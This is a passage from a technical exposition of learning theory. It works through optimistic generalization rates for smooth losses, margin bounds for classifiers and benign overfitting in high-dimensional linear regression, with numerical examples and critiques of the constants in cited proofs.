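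Take H = 1, R_n² = 1/n and a predictor with zero training loss. Leaving out the confidence term, the last step of Srebro and colleagues' proof gives a risk of at most 109·r*, with

109·r* = 109 × 2646·ln³(64n)/n = 288,414·ln³(64n)/n.

At n = 10,000 this is about 69,000. It falls below 1 only at n ≈ 5.4 billion. (The figure of 7 billion in the previous section was for squared loss, which has H = 2, with the smaller constant 72 in place of 109.)

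The theorem states that its constant K is below 10^5, but the constants in the proof multiply to 288,414. Using 72 instead of 109 reduces the product to 190,512, which is still above 10^5. Writing ln³ n instead of ln³(64n) increases the required K further, by a factor of 3 at n = 10,000. The proof also drops a factor of 2 when it takes the square root of the bound on fat(ε), and another factor of 2 because of the two definitions of scale. Restoring both could multiply r* by as much as 16, which would raise the threshold from 5.4 billion to about 120 billion examples.

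Most of this size comes from constants rather than logarithms. At n = 10,000, the full factor multiplying H·R_n² in r* is 6.3 million. The integral over the scales ε is about 9 times R_n, which contributes a factor of only about 82 when squared.

### One pass over the data

If the loss is convex in the weights, a simple algorithm, projected gradient descent, has an optimistic rate with no logarithms and small constants. It starts at w_1 = 0 and uses each example once. At example i, it moves from w_i to w_i − ηg_i, where η is the step size and g_i is the gradient of the loss on that example at w_i. If the result is outside the allowed convex set of weight vectors, it moves to the nearest point in the set. It outputs the average of w_1, …, w_n.

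Let w* be the comparison vector, with ‖w*‖² ≤ 2B², and suppose the gradient of the loss changes at most H times as fast as w. Expanding the squared distance to w* gives

‖w_{i+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_i − w*‖² − 2η⟨g_i, w_i − w*⟩ + η²‖g_i‖².

By convexity, the inner product is at least the loss of w_i minus the loss of w* on example i. By the self-bounding lemma, ‖g_i‖² is at most 2H times the loss of w_i. Write S for the average of the losses that the algorithm meets along the way, and S* for the average loss of w* on the same examples. Summing over the n steps, the distances cancel except for the first and last, and

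S − S* ≤ B²/(ηn) + ηH·S.

The proof needs only the sum of the squared gradients, which the self-bounding lemma bounds by the total loss. This bound holds even if one example accounts for most of the loss, so the proof doesn't need maximum-distance covers or a supremum over the class.

The vector w_i depends only on earlier examples, so its expected loss on example i is its expected risk. Taking expectations turns S* into the risk of w*, which we take to be L*, and S into the average expected risk of the w_i. By convexity, the output has at most this risk. With a = HB²/n, the step size

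η = B²/(HB² + √(H²B⁴ + HB²·n·L*))

gives an expected excess risk of at most 2a + 2√(a² + a·L*), and therefore of at most

4HB²/n + 2√(HB²·L*/n).

Srebro and colleagues state this bound, although their formula for η omits the B² in the numerator. For linear predictors with inputs and weights of length at most 1 and H = 1, B² is 1/2. At n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0002 if L* = 0 and 0.0016 if L* = 0.01. On the perpendicular vectors with label 0, every gradient at w = 0 is zero, so the algorithm stays at the perfect predictor, while ERM may choose a vector missing from the sample.

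Choosing the step size requires an upper bound on L*, and the guarantee holds on average over samples. If w* is the best vector in the allowed set, the excess risk cannot be negative, so Markov's inequality gives a high-probability version, but with 1/δ in place of log(1/δ).

Mirror descent extends the algorithm to other norms, which matters for sparse prediction. Suppose a good predictor uses only k of d features, these k features are uncorrelated, and features and labels lie between −1 and 1. The absolute values of its weights then sum to at most about 2√k. ERM with a limit on this sum has excess risk of order k·log d/n + √(k·L·log d/n) times powers of log n, where L is the risk of the sparse predictor. Mirror descent with an entropy penalty removes the powers of log n but keeps log d.

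### Penalised empirical risk minimisation

Srebro and colleagues prove a similar bound for minimising L̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over all n examples at once, a method closer to ERM. Their proof measures how much the minimiser ŵ changes when a fresh example z′ replaces one training example z. Let ŵ′ be the minimiser after the replacement.

The penalty makes the objective λ-strongly convex, so its value at ŵ′ exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖². The two objectives differ only in one example with weight 1/n, so this excess is also at most 1/n times the distance between ŵ and ŵ′ times the sum of two gradients: that of the loss of ŵ′ on z, and that of ŵ on z′. The self-bounding lemma then gives

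‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖ ≤ (4√H/(λn))·(√(loss of ŵ′ on z) + √(loss of ŵ on z′)).

In both losses, the predictor has not seen the example in training, so each has expectation E L(ŵ). Multiplying the distance by the gradient of the loss of ŵ′ on z shows that removing z from the sample raises the expected loss on z by at most (32H/(λn))·E L(ŵ). This rise is exactly the expected gap between risk and empirical risk. Since ŵ minimises the penalised objective,

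E L(ŵ) − L* ≤ λB² + (32H/(λn))·E L(ŵ).

With λ = 1/(ηn), this is the inequality for one pass over the data, with 32H in place of H. Srebro and colleagues' choice of λ leads to the bound

256HB²/n + √(2048HB²·L*/n).

For H = 1, B² = 1/2, n = 10,000 and L* = 0.01, this is 0.045. It's about 28 times the bound for a single pass, but it has no logarithms and does not depend on the range b of the loss.

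A penalty can localise even more strongly if the learner starts from good predictors for related tasks. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2014), in *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*, study predictors of the form ⟨w, x⟩ plus a fixed weighted combination of those predictors, with a strongly convex penalty λΩ(w). When Ω(0) = 0, the regularised objective at w = 0 equals the training loss of the combination, so the minimiser ŵ has λΩ(ŵ) at most that loss. If the combination has low training loss, ŵ is therefore restricted to small weights without a fixed-point argument.

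If the combination has risk R_0 and Ω is 1-strongly convex, the gap between the risk and the empirical risk of the learned predictor is of order

H·R_0/(λ√n) + H√(ρ·R_0/(λn)),

apart from a confidence term, where ρ is a limit on Ω for the weights of the combination. There is no power of log n, and both terms are at most of order 1/n when R_0 is of order 1/n and λ is fixed. If R_0 = 0, the risk equals the empirical risk with probability one. Kuzborskij and Orabona present their bound on the complexity of smooth losses as an alternative to the one by Srebro and colleagues under much weaker assumptions. Their setting is linear, however, and the rate is fast only if the auxiliary predictors already do well.

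More recent work on single-pass methods improves the constants in front of 1/n. Chen, Ding and Fang (2026), in *Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction*, assume the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the linear prediction, with a ratio α between its largest and smallest second derivatives. They compare their algorithm with ERM, for which local Rademacher complexity gives an excess risk of ε after about α·σ_0²/ε examples, where σ_0² depends on the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Their algorithm, which adds momentum to gradient descent, replaces σ_0² with σ_*², which depends only on the gradients at the best predictor. For half the squared loss with d features and independent noise of variance v, α is 1 and σ_*² is dv, so this term gives the familiar rate dv/n.

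The algorithm needs further examples to get close to the optimum, and their number depends on how unevenly the inputs vary but not on ε. If the model is misspecified, the sample size includes another term that grows like ε^(−1/3), which is smaller than 1/ε when ε is small. Chen and colleagues also prove that α·σ_*²/ε is the best possible sample size under these assumptions on the loss.

### Why the theorem uses worst-case complexity

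The proof of the lemma builds a sample by repeating shattered points. Such a sample may be very unlikely under the actual distribution, but the worst-case complexity is taken over all samples, including this one. The matrix-completion problem from the previous section shows why the expected complexity can't always replace the worst-case complexity.

An N × N matrix can act as a predictor that takes the position of an entry as input and returns that entry. The trace norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. *Concentration-Based Guarantees for Low-Rank Matrix Reconstruction* (Foygel and Srebro, 2011) bounds the expected complexity of the matrices with trace norm at most N by a constant times √(N·log N/n), if the n observed positions are uniformly random. With absolute error as the loss, about N·log N observations are therefore enough to reach a small fixed error, far fewer than the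 N² entries.

For squared error, Foygel and Srebro show that no estimator can succeed without an assumption that rules out "spiky" matrices. For example, an N × N matrix whose only non-zero entry is +N or −N, at a random position, has rank 1 and trace norm N, so L* = 0. With N = 1,000 and n = 100,000 observations, the sample misses the entry with probability 0.9. Since its sign is then unknown, any prediction has an expected squared error of at least N² at that position, which adds at least 1 to the average over all N² entries. Under absolute error, missing the entry adds only N/N² = 0.001.

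If n grows like N^1.5, the expected complexity tends to zero while the probability of missing the entry tends to one. The worst-case complexity correctly stays large, because a sample that repeats the spike's position gives at least N/√(2n).

The example rules out an optimistic bound that measures difficulty only by the expected complexity, but not one that also contains the confidence term b·log(1/δ)/n. The squared loss here ranges up to at least N², so b/n is at least 10 in the numerical example. A Lipschitz loss, such as absolute error, would limit how much a spike adds to the loss. Srebro and colleagues extend their conjecture about smooth Lipschitz losses to smooth bounded ones, and to the empirical complexity.

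For matrices, another remedy is to limit the max-norm instead of the trace norm. The max-norm is at least as large as the largest entry, so a limit on it excludes large spikes. With max-norm at most A, the complexity is at most 12A·√(2N/n) on every sample, and the smooth-loss theorem applies. Foygel and Srebro use it for matrices that are close to one of rank k with entries between −1 and 1. If the best rank-k approximation has mean squared error σ², an excess error of ε requires a number of observations of order

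(kN/ε)·((σ² + ε)/ε)·log³(1/ε).

The logarithm contains 1/ε instead of n because the lemma's proof gives ln(B/R_n), which grows only as the complexity R_n falls relative to the largest prediction B. The log³ factor may therefore be much smaller than log³ n when the number of observations per unknown parameter is moderate.

### Predictors with several outputs

The covering-number argument also gives a contraction inequality for predictors with K outputs, such as one score for each class. *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (Maurer, 2016) extends ordinary contraction to losses that are Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm of the output vector. When the outputs have similar complexities, the resulting bound can grow linearly in K.

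Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, obtain √K for losses that change at most D times as fast as the output that changes most. They cover each output separately in maximum distance and combine the covers, so the logarithms of the covering numbers add up to at most K times the largest. Dudley's integral takes the square root, which turns K into √K. From there the proof follows Srebro and colleagues, using fat-shattering dimension to return to Rademacher complexity. The bound is

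C·D·√K·log^(1.5+a)(n)·max_j R_n(H_j),

where H_j contains the j-th outputs, a > 0 is arbitrary, the constant C depends on a, and the outputs and losses have a bounded range. The extra a comes from using Rudelson and Vershynin's proved covering bound instead of the conjectured one. For K-means clustering, which summarises data by K centres, this improves the rate from K/√n to √(K/n), up to logarithms.

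The worst-case complexity is necessary here too. Foster and Rakhlin take K perpendicular inputs, each repeated n/K times, and predictors whose j-th output is +1 or −1 on the j-th input and 0 on all others. The loss function is the largest output. On this sample, each output has complexity at most 1/√(Kn) because it is zero on most examples. The largest output can vary with the random signs on every input, so its complexity is at least √(K/(8n)). With K = 100 and n = 10,000, these values are 0.001 and 0.035, and their ratio of 35 exceeds √K = 10. A sample that repeats a single input raises the complexity of one output to at least 1/√(2n) = 0.007, so with the worst-case complexity the example is consistent with a factor of √K.

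## Large-margin classification: a smooth loss in place of the zero-one loss

The smooth-loss theorem does not cover the zero-one loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 when a prediction changes sign. Margin bounds avoid the jump by counting as errors the training examples that a classifier gets right only narrowly.

A real-valued predictor h classifies x by the sign of h(x). Its margin on an example (x, y), with y = ±1, is y·h(x), which is positive when the sign is correct. The margin error M_γ(h) is the fraction of training examples with margin below γ. For a linear predictor with a unit weight vector, the margin is the distance from x to the separating hyperplane, with a minus sign if x lies on the wrong side. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) chooses the hyperplane that maximises the smallest margin on the training data.

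### The ramp and its kink

Write err(h) for the probability that y·h(x) ≤ 0. To bound it, we need a continuous loss φ that is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above γ, and somewhere between 0 and 1 otherwise. The risk under φ is then at least err(h), and the empirical risk under φ is at most M_γ(h). The usual choice, which Koltchinskii and Panchenko used in 2002, is the ramp, which falls in a straight line from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin γ. Its slope is 1/γ, so contraction gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

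err(h) ≤ M_γ(h) + 2R_n/γ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For linear predictors with inputs and weights of length at most 1, the complexity term is 2/(γ√n), even if every training example has a margin above γ.

The kink at γ causes this slow rate. Consider 2n equally likely inputs x_i = (e_0 + e_i)/√2, where e_0, e_1, … are perpendicular unit vectors, and let every label be +1. Take γ = 0.1 and give w a weight of √2γ on e_0 and zero on e_i for each x_i in the sample. Every training example then has margin exactly γ and ramp loss zero. The sample misses at least n of the inputs, and w can have a weight of −0.7/√n on each missing direction while keeping its norm at most 1. This lowers the margin on each missing input by about 0.5/√n, so the ramp risk is at least about 0.25/(γ√n), or 0.0025 at n = 10^6. The classifier still makes no mistakes, since all its margins are positive, so the 1/√n rate is correct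 for the ramp risk but too pessimistic for the error rate.

### The cosine ramp

Srebro and colleagues replace the straight line with half a cosine wave:

φ(t) = (1 + cos(πt/γ))/2 for 0 < t < γ.

This function is flat at both ends. On the missing inputs in the example, its value is about 0.00006, compared with 0.005 for the ramp.

The paper gives the loss's smoothness constant as π²/(4γ²), which is too small by a factor of 2. The second derivative between 0 and γ is −(π²/(2γ²))·cos(πt/γ), so H = π²/(2γ²) ≈ 4.9/γ². No function that falls from 1 to 0 between 0 and γ, with zero slope at both ends, can have a constant below 4/γ². The size of its slope at t is at most H times the distance to the nearer end, so the total drop, which is 1, is at most Hγ²/4. The correction affects only the constants.

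The smooth-loss theorem with this H and b = 1 gives, for a fixed γ,

err(h) ≤ M_γ(h) + K·{ √M_γ(h)·(log^1.5 n·R_n/γ + √(log(1/δ)/n)) + log³ n·R_n²/γ² + log(1/δ)/n },

where K absorbs the factor π²/2 and R_n is the worst-case Rademacher complexity of the predictors. The cosine ramp appears only in the proof. The bound holds for every predictor in the class, whatever loss we used to train it.

In practice we want to choose γ after seeing the training margins. Let b now be the largest possible prediction. We apply the bound at the margins b/2, b/4, b/8, … and allow the k-th a failure probability proportional to δ/k². For any γ ≤ b, one of these margins lies between γ/2 and γ. Replacing γ with this margin cannot increase the margin error, and it multiplies 1/γ² by at most 4. Since k is at most log₂(2b/γ), the union bound adds about 2·log log(2b/γ) to log(1/δ). If γ > b, then M_γ(h) = 1 and the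 bound holds trivially. The result is Srebro and colleagues' margin theorem, which has log(log(4b/γ)/δ) in place of log(1/δ). With b = 1 and γ = 0.1, k is 4 and the extra term is 2.8/n.

In *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds*, Cortes, Mohri and Suresh (2020) prove a similar theorem with smaller constants. They group the losses by their total on the sample and bound the complexity of each group under the actual distribution. To get an explicit bound for the cosine ramp, however, they also use the worst-case complexity.

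### A linear example

If inputs and weights have length at most 1, γ = 0.1, n = 10^6 and there are no margin errors, then R_n ≤ 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the slow rate 1/(γ√n) is 0.01 and the fast rate 1/(γ²n) is 0.0001. But the fast rate also has a factor of log³ n, about 2,600, which raises it to 0.26. The slow bound has no logarithm, so it is smaller until n reaches about 17 billion.

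Including the constants makes the comparison worse. With the constants from Srebro and colleagues' proof, the complexity term is about 830,000 and falls below 1 only after about 5 trillion examples. Cortes and colleagues' formula gives about 135,000. The slow bound, with its constants included, is 0.021 at δ = 0.05.

### PAC-Bayes margin bounds

For linear classifiers, PAC-Bayes theory gives a bound with only one logarithm. The theory applies to predictors drawn at random from a distribution Q, which we choose after seeing the data. The complexity term is roughly the relative entropy of Q from a distribution P fixed in advance, divided by n.

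Let w have length 1. Let P be a standard normal distribution centred at zero, and let Q be the same distribution centred at μw. Their relative entropy is μ²/2. On an example where w has margin at least γ, the score of a random classifier drawn from Q has mean at least μγ and standard deviation at most 1, so the random classifier errs with probability at most e^(−μ²γ²/2). Making this bound 1/n requires μ² = 2 ln n/γ², and the complexity term is then ln n/(γ²n). The logarithm arises because the noise must be small compared with the margin. Whenever w errs, the random classifier errs with probability at least 1/2, so the error rate of w is at most twice that of the random classifier.

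David McAllester's 2003 version avoids the factor of 2 on the margin error but contains a term √((ln n + ln(1/δ))/n) that remains even when M_γ = 0. In the example, this term is 0.004, while ln n/(γ²n) is 0.0014. Srebro and colleagues point out that such bounds apply only to linear predictors, whereas theirs holds for any class.

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) uses smoothness instead of margins to pass from the random predictor to its mean. The Jensen gap is the difference between the average loss under Q and the loss at the mean weight vector. A PAC-Bayes bound for the random predictor therefore also holds for the mean predictor if we add the difference between the expected Jensen gap on new data and its average on the sample. For linear predictors with logistic loss and noise variance σ² in each weight, the gap is at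 most σ²/8 on any example. The paper also bounds the Rademacher complexity of these gaps for general smooth and Lipschitz losses.

The new bound applies to the training loss itself, and all the added terms vanish as n grows. An earlier margin-based method for neural networks, by Banerjee and colleagues, leaves a term that depends on γ and does not shrink with n. But the new bound has a 1/√n rate. Its proof uses smoothness to limit the effect of noise in the weights, and does not use the self-bounding lemma that makes optimistic rates possible.

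### How many logarithms halfspaces need

Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, removed McAllester's extra term. With probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier and every margin γ satisfy

err(w) ≤ M_γ(w) + c·(√(M_γ(w)·A) + A), where A = ln n/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n.

The proof projects the inputs and weights at random into k dimensions and rounds the weights to a grid. About e^(ck) grid vectors are enough, so a union bound over them adds a term of order k/n to the bound. The projection and rounding change a given margin by more than γ/2 with probability at most about e^(−cγ²k), which is small enough when k is of order ln n/γ².

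Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, sharpened this to

err(w) ≤ M_γ + c·{ √(M_γ·(ln(e/M_γ)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n }

for margins between 1/√n and 1. They noticed that rounding affects the error on the sample in almost the same way as the error on new data, so only the difference matters. After rescaling the inputs to length 1, the probability that rounding moves an example across the threshold depends only on its original margin. As a function of that margin, it has slope at most about e^(−cγ²k)/γ. Contraction then bounds the difference by a multiple of e^(−cγ²k)/(γ√n), where the older proof had e^(−cγ²k). This allows a smaller k, of order ln(e/M_γ)/γ².

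The table compares the bounds on err(w) − M_γ(w) at γ = 0.1 and n = 10^6, without constants or terms in δ. The row with ln² n is the original margin bound of Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor from 1999.

| Bound | Complexity term if M_γ = 0 | M_γ = 0 | M_γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp and contraction | 1/(γ√n) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cosine ramp | ln³ n/(γ²n) | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor | ln² n/(γ²n) | 0.019 | 0.14 |
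| McAllester | ln n/(γ²n) + √(ln n/n) | 0.0051 | 0.0088 |
| Grønlund and colleagues | ln n/(γ²n) | 0.0014 | 0.0051 |
| Larsen and Schalburg | ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |

A lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues matches Larsen and Schalburg's result up to constants. For some distributions, there is a halfspace with the stated margin error on the sample whose error rate is higher by the amount in the bound. Any bound that covers every halfspace must therefore include the remaining logarithm.

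The inputs x_i show where the log factor comes from. Suppose there are N = 138,000 of them, so that a sample of 10^6 misses about 100. As before, give w a weight of √2γ on e_0, which puts every training example at margin 0.1. A weight of −√2γ on a missing direction reduces the margin on that input to zero, which counts as an error. The limit on the length of w allows 49 such weights in addition to the one on e_0, because 50·2γ² = 1. The error rate is 49/138,000 = 0.00036, or 3.6 times 1/(γ²n). For general n and γ, this construction gives an error of order ln(γ²n)/(γ²n).

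### Algorithms that avoid the logarithm

An SVM would not choose this w. On the same sample, its weight vector is positive on e_0 and zero on the missing directions, so it classifies every input correctly. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, prove that on separable data the SVM and the Perceptron both have error of order

r²/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n,

where r is the length of the longest training input and γ is the smallest training margin. Grønlund and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on the order of 1/(γ²n) in general.

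The Perceptron adds y·x to its weights after each mistake and stops after a full pass without any. If it uses no bias term, it makes at most k = r²/γ² mistakes, so its final classifier depends on at most k examples and would not change if the others were deleted. The error bound has no ln n factor because we can cut the sample into 2k blocks and choose k that contain all the examples the classifier depends on. The other half of the sample then acts as fresh test data on which the classifier makes no errors. There are at most 4^k ways to choose the k blocks, and a union bound over them gives an error of at most (2k·ln 4 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n. With k = 100, n = 10^6 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.0003.

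The SVM is harder to analyse because its solution can depend on many more than r²/γ² examples, and with the inputs x_i it depends on every distinct input in the sample. In *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026) prove the log-free bound for SVMs without a bias term by a counting argument. They scale the weights so that each training example imposes the constraint y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ 1, and assume that all inputs have length at most 1. Suppose we remove q examples, and the SVM solution for the rest has squared length at most k and misclassifies all q. At most e^(8k+2q) sets of q examples have this property, however large n is. The number of all sets of q examples grows like n^q, so counting them all would bring back the ln n.

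### Gradient descent on separable data

Many linear classifiers are trained by gradient descent on a smooth loss such as the logistic loss. If the data are separable, this loss has no minimiser, because lengthening a weight vector that separates the data always reduces it. The direction of the weights converges to that of the SVM solution, but so slowly that margin bounds become useful only after a number of steps exponential in n and γ. *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Schliserman and Koren, 2023) instead bounds the risk after any number of steps T.

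They assume that inputs have length at most 1 and that some unit vector w* has margin at least γ on every example. The loss is convex, H-smooth and decreases to zero as the margin grows. Let u be a margin at which the loss is at most ε. The vector (u/γ)·w* then has loss at most ε on every example. For a suitable ε and a step size η ≤ 1/(2H), comparing gradient descent with this vector shows that the weights stay within 4u/γ of the origin and that the training loss is at most 3u²/(γ²ηT). Inserting both facts into the smooth-loss theorem gives a risk of order

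(u²/γ²)·(1/(ηT) + H·(log³ n + log(1/δ))/n),

apart from a smaller confidence term. For the logistic loss, u is about ln T.

Schliserman and Koren also prove a lower bound of order H·u²/(γ²n) when T is large. They describe their upper and lower bounds as matching up to constants, but the lower bound lacks the upper bound's log³ n factor. With γ = 0.1 and n = T = 10^6, ln²T/(γ²n) is 0.019, and multiplying by log³ n gives about 50.

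The lower bound also concerns the worst loss with a given tail. Its example contains an input that has probability 1/n and is absent from more than a third of samples. The learned weights give this input a negative margin of order u/γ, where the loss in the example grows quadratically. The logistic loss grows only linearly there, so the same example would give a lower bound of only ln T/(γn). Schliserman and Koren leave open whether Lipschitz losses have a better rate.

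The fast rate can disappear when the loss has a heavier tail. If the loss falls like 1/u², the bound is of order (1/√T + √T/n)/γ, ignoring log³ n. The best T is of order n, which gives a bound of order 1/(γ√n). This rate is slow even though the data are separable, because only very long weight vectors have a small loss. Beyond that point, more steps increase the risk, although the error rate need not rise.

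For the logistic loss, a single pass over the data avoids the log³ n factor. With (ln n/γ)·w* as the comparison vector, the bound from the previous section gives an expected risk of at most 0.0096 when γ = 0.1 and n = 10^6. Since the logistic loss is at least ln 2 on every mistake, the expected error rate is at most 0.014.

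## Linear regression that fits noisy data exactly

The classifiers with no training errors in the previous section learned from separable data. Linear regression with more features than examples can reach zero training error even when the labels are noisy. Its training error is then far below the lowest possible risk, which is normally a sign of harmful overfitting. In some problems, however, its risk is still close to the lowest possible. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and much of the interest in it comes from neural networks that behave similarly.

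Suppose y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of x. Under squared loss, L* = σ², and the excess risk of w is the mean square of ⟨w − w*, x⟩. If the number of features d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit all n labels exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator ŵ is the shortest of them, and gradient descent started at zero converges to it.

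### One useful feature and ten million weak ones

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a setting with a few useful features and a very large number of weak, irrelevant ones. For example, take one useful feature with variance 1 and weight 1, and 10 million weak features with variance 0.00001 each, all independent and normal. The variances of the weak features add up to 100. Let σ = 1 and n = 10,000.

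The weak parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular, and each part has squared length close to 100, so the weak features can fit the noise in each example almost separately. On the useful feature, ŵ behaves like ridge regression with penalty 100, so its weight is about 10,000/10,100 = 0.99. The weights on the weak features have a squared length of about 10,000/100 = 100, but on a new input they add only 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001 to the risk. The total risk of ŵ is about 1.0012, compared with 2 for predicting zero everywhere.

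Benign overfitting requires many more features (d) than examples (n). Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro show that with Gaussian inputs, even the best interpolator, chosen with full knowledge of w* and the covariance, has expected risk σ²(d − 1)/(d − 1 − n). With d = 2n, this is about 2σ².

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for ŵ when the inputs are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the weak features, and let its trace Tr Σ be the sum of their variances. If there are k strong directions, the noise adds an excess risk of order

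σ²·(k/n + n/R), where R = (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²).

R is the effective number of weak directions, which equals their actual number when they all have the same variance. In the example, k/n = 0.0001 and n/R = 0.001. The bound contains an unspecified constant, but this constant multiplies an excess risk that tends to zero, so the product also tends to zero. The analysis applies only to the minimum-norm interpolator, whereas a bound based on Rademacher complexity could cover every predictor with a small norm.

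### Why a constant of 2 is too large

A ball that contains ŵ must have a radius of at least about 10. The Rademacher complexity R_n of this ball is about 1, so R_n² is about σ². More data does not reduce R_n², because the weights that fit the noise have length σ√(n/Tr Σ), which grows with n. For a predictor with zero training error, Srebro and colleagues' smooth-loss theorem bounds the risk by a multiple of R_n², which here is about the same multiple of σ². With a multiple of 2, the bound would already be no better than the risk of predicting zero. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro put the theorem's factor at 200,000·log³ n, or about 156 million at n = 10,000.

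Localising around w* does not help either. By the eigenvalue formula from the section on kernel regression, the weak features keep the local complexity near 1 for every radius r above 0.001, so the fixed point r* is at least about 1. The mean squared difference between the predictions of ŵ and w* is only 0.0012 on new inputs, but about 1 on the training inputs, where the difference equals the noise. Localisation with data-dependent radii relies on these two values being similar.

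Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro also prove that the largest absolute difference between risk and empirical risk over the ball grows without limit as n increases. Adapting an argument from Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, they show that a gap remains even among the predictors that the algorithm typically returns. Reversing the sign of every weak feature in the sample gives an equally likely sample, whose interpolator has the opposite weights on those features. On the original sample, this interpolator errs by about 2ξ on each example, so its training error is about 4σ², while its risk is about σ².

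It does no harm if a predictor's training error exceeds its risk, so this argument rules out only bounds on the absolute difference between the two. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro therefore take the supremum over predictors with zero training error. In their setting, the worst interpolator with norm up to α‖ŵ‖ has risk α²σ² in the limit, so an interpolator whose norm is 5% above the minimum has risk at most about 1.10σ².

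### The sharp bound for Gaussian inputs

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a bound of this kind for Gaussian inputs with any covariance. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extended it to predictors with any training error. Leaving out terms that vanish as n grows, every weight vector w satisfies, with high probability,

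√L(w) ≤ √L̂(w) + ‖w‖·√(Tr Σ/n).

The omitted terms are small if there are far fewer than n strong directions and no weak direction dominates the others. The last term is the expected Rademacher complexity of a ball of radius ‖w‖, restricted to the weak features. For Gaussian inputs, this complexity is exactly what we get by replacing the randomly signed average of the inputs with a normal vector of covariance Σ/n. Squaring both sides gives

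L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + 2R_n·√L̂(w) + R_n²,

which is the optimistic bound without log³ n and with a factor of 1 on R_n².

The proof uses Gordon's theorem, a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs and let v = w − w*, so that the vector of training errors is ξ − Xv. Gordon's theorem lets us replace the random matrix X by two independent normal vectors: g, with n standard normal entries, and x, which is distributed like a new input. For the purpose of a lower bound, the length of ξ − Xv behaves like

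‖ξ − s·g‖ − ⟨v, x⟩,

where s² is the excess risk of w. The vectors ξ and g are almost perpendicular, so the first term is about √(n(σ² + s²)) = √(n·L(w)). The inner product ⟨v, x⟩ is at most about ‖w‖√(Tr Σ), since the fixed vector w* contributes little. The length of the training errors is √(n·L̂(w)), so dividing by √n gives the bound. The argument treats the strong directions separately. It avoids symmetrisation, contraction and covering numbers, the steps that produced the constants and logarithms in earlier sections.

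Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, obtain the bound in another form. Again without the vanishing terms, for every K > 1,

L(w) ≤ (K/(K − 1))·L̂(w) + K·R_n².

This bound has the same form as the localisation theorem, with R_n² in place of 704r*. Minimising over K gives the version with square roots. For a D-Lipschitz loss, the same method gives L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + D·R_n, where the complexity term D·R_n is half the 2D·R_n in the global bound.

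### From the norm to the risk

To apply the bound to ŵ, we need its norm. One way to fit the data is to add to w* a vector u of weak-feature weights that fits the noise. The length of u is about σ√(n/Tr Σ), and ŵ is at least as short as w* + u. Hence

‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/Tr Σ).

Since L̂(ŵ) = 0, the sharp bound gives

L(ŵ) ≤ (σ + ‖w*‖·√(Tr Σ/n))².

With σ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1, Tr Σ = 100 and n = 10,000, the norm is at most 11, and the risk is at most 121 × 100/10,000 = 1.21.

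Most of the gap between 1.21 and the noise level comes from adding the lengths of w* and u. The two vectors are almost perpendicular, so the squared norm of their sum is closer to 1 + 100 = 101 than to 121. Zhou and colleagues (2022) use this to improve the bound to σ² + ‖w*‖²·Tr Σ/n, which is 1.01.

The next table varies the total variance of the 10 million weak features, keeping the other numbers fixed.

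| Tr Σ | Bound on ‖ŵ‖ | Bound from adding lengths | Improved bound | Approximate risk of ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 1.009 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |

In the last row, the weak features are strong enough to absorb both the noise and half of the signal, so the weight on the useful feature drops to 0.5.

The bounds in the table leave out the vanishing terms, which can be large at n = 10,000. With the constants that Zhou et al. (2021) prove, one of these terms multiplies the bound by up to 1.87 when δ = 0.05. At n = 1 million, this factor is 1.09.

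Koehler and colleagues conclude that L(ŵ) converges to σ² if k/n, ‖w*‖²·Tr Σ/n and n/R all tend to zero. These conditions are slightly more general than those of *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, whose second condition uses the total variance of all features, including the strong ones.

The predictor need not fit the data exactly. The vector w* + t·u, with t between 0 and 1, fits a fraction t of the noise and has training error about (1 − t)² and squared norm about 1 + 100t². The bound is 1.21 at t = 0, 1.02 at t = 1/2 and 1.01 at t = 1. Under the same three conditions, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove that ERM over a ball of any radius above ‖w*‖ has risk converging to σ², so once the ball is large enough for the signal, the amount of noise that ERM fits makes almost no difference to the risk.

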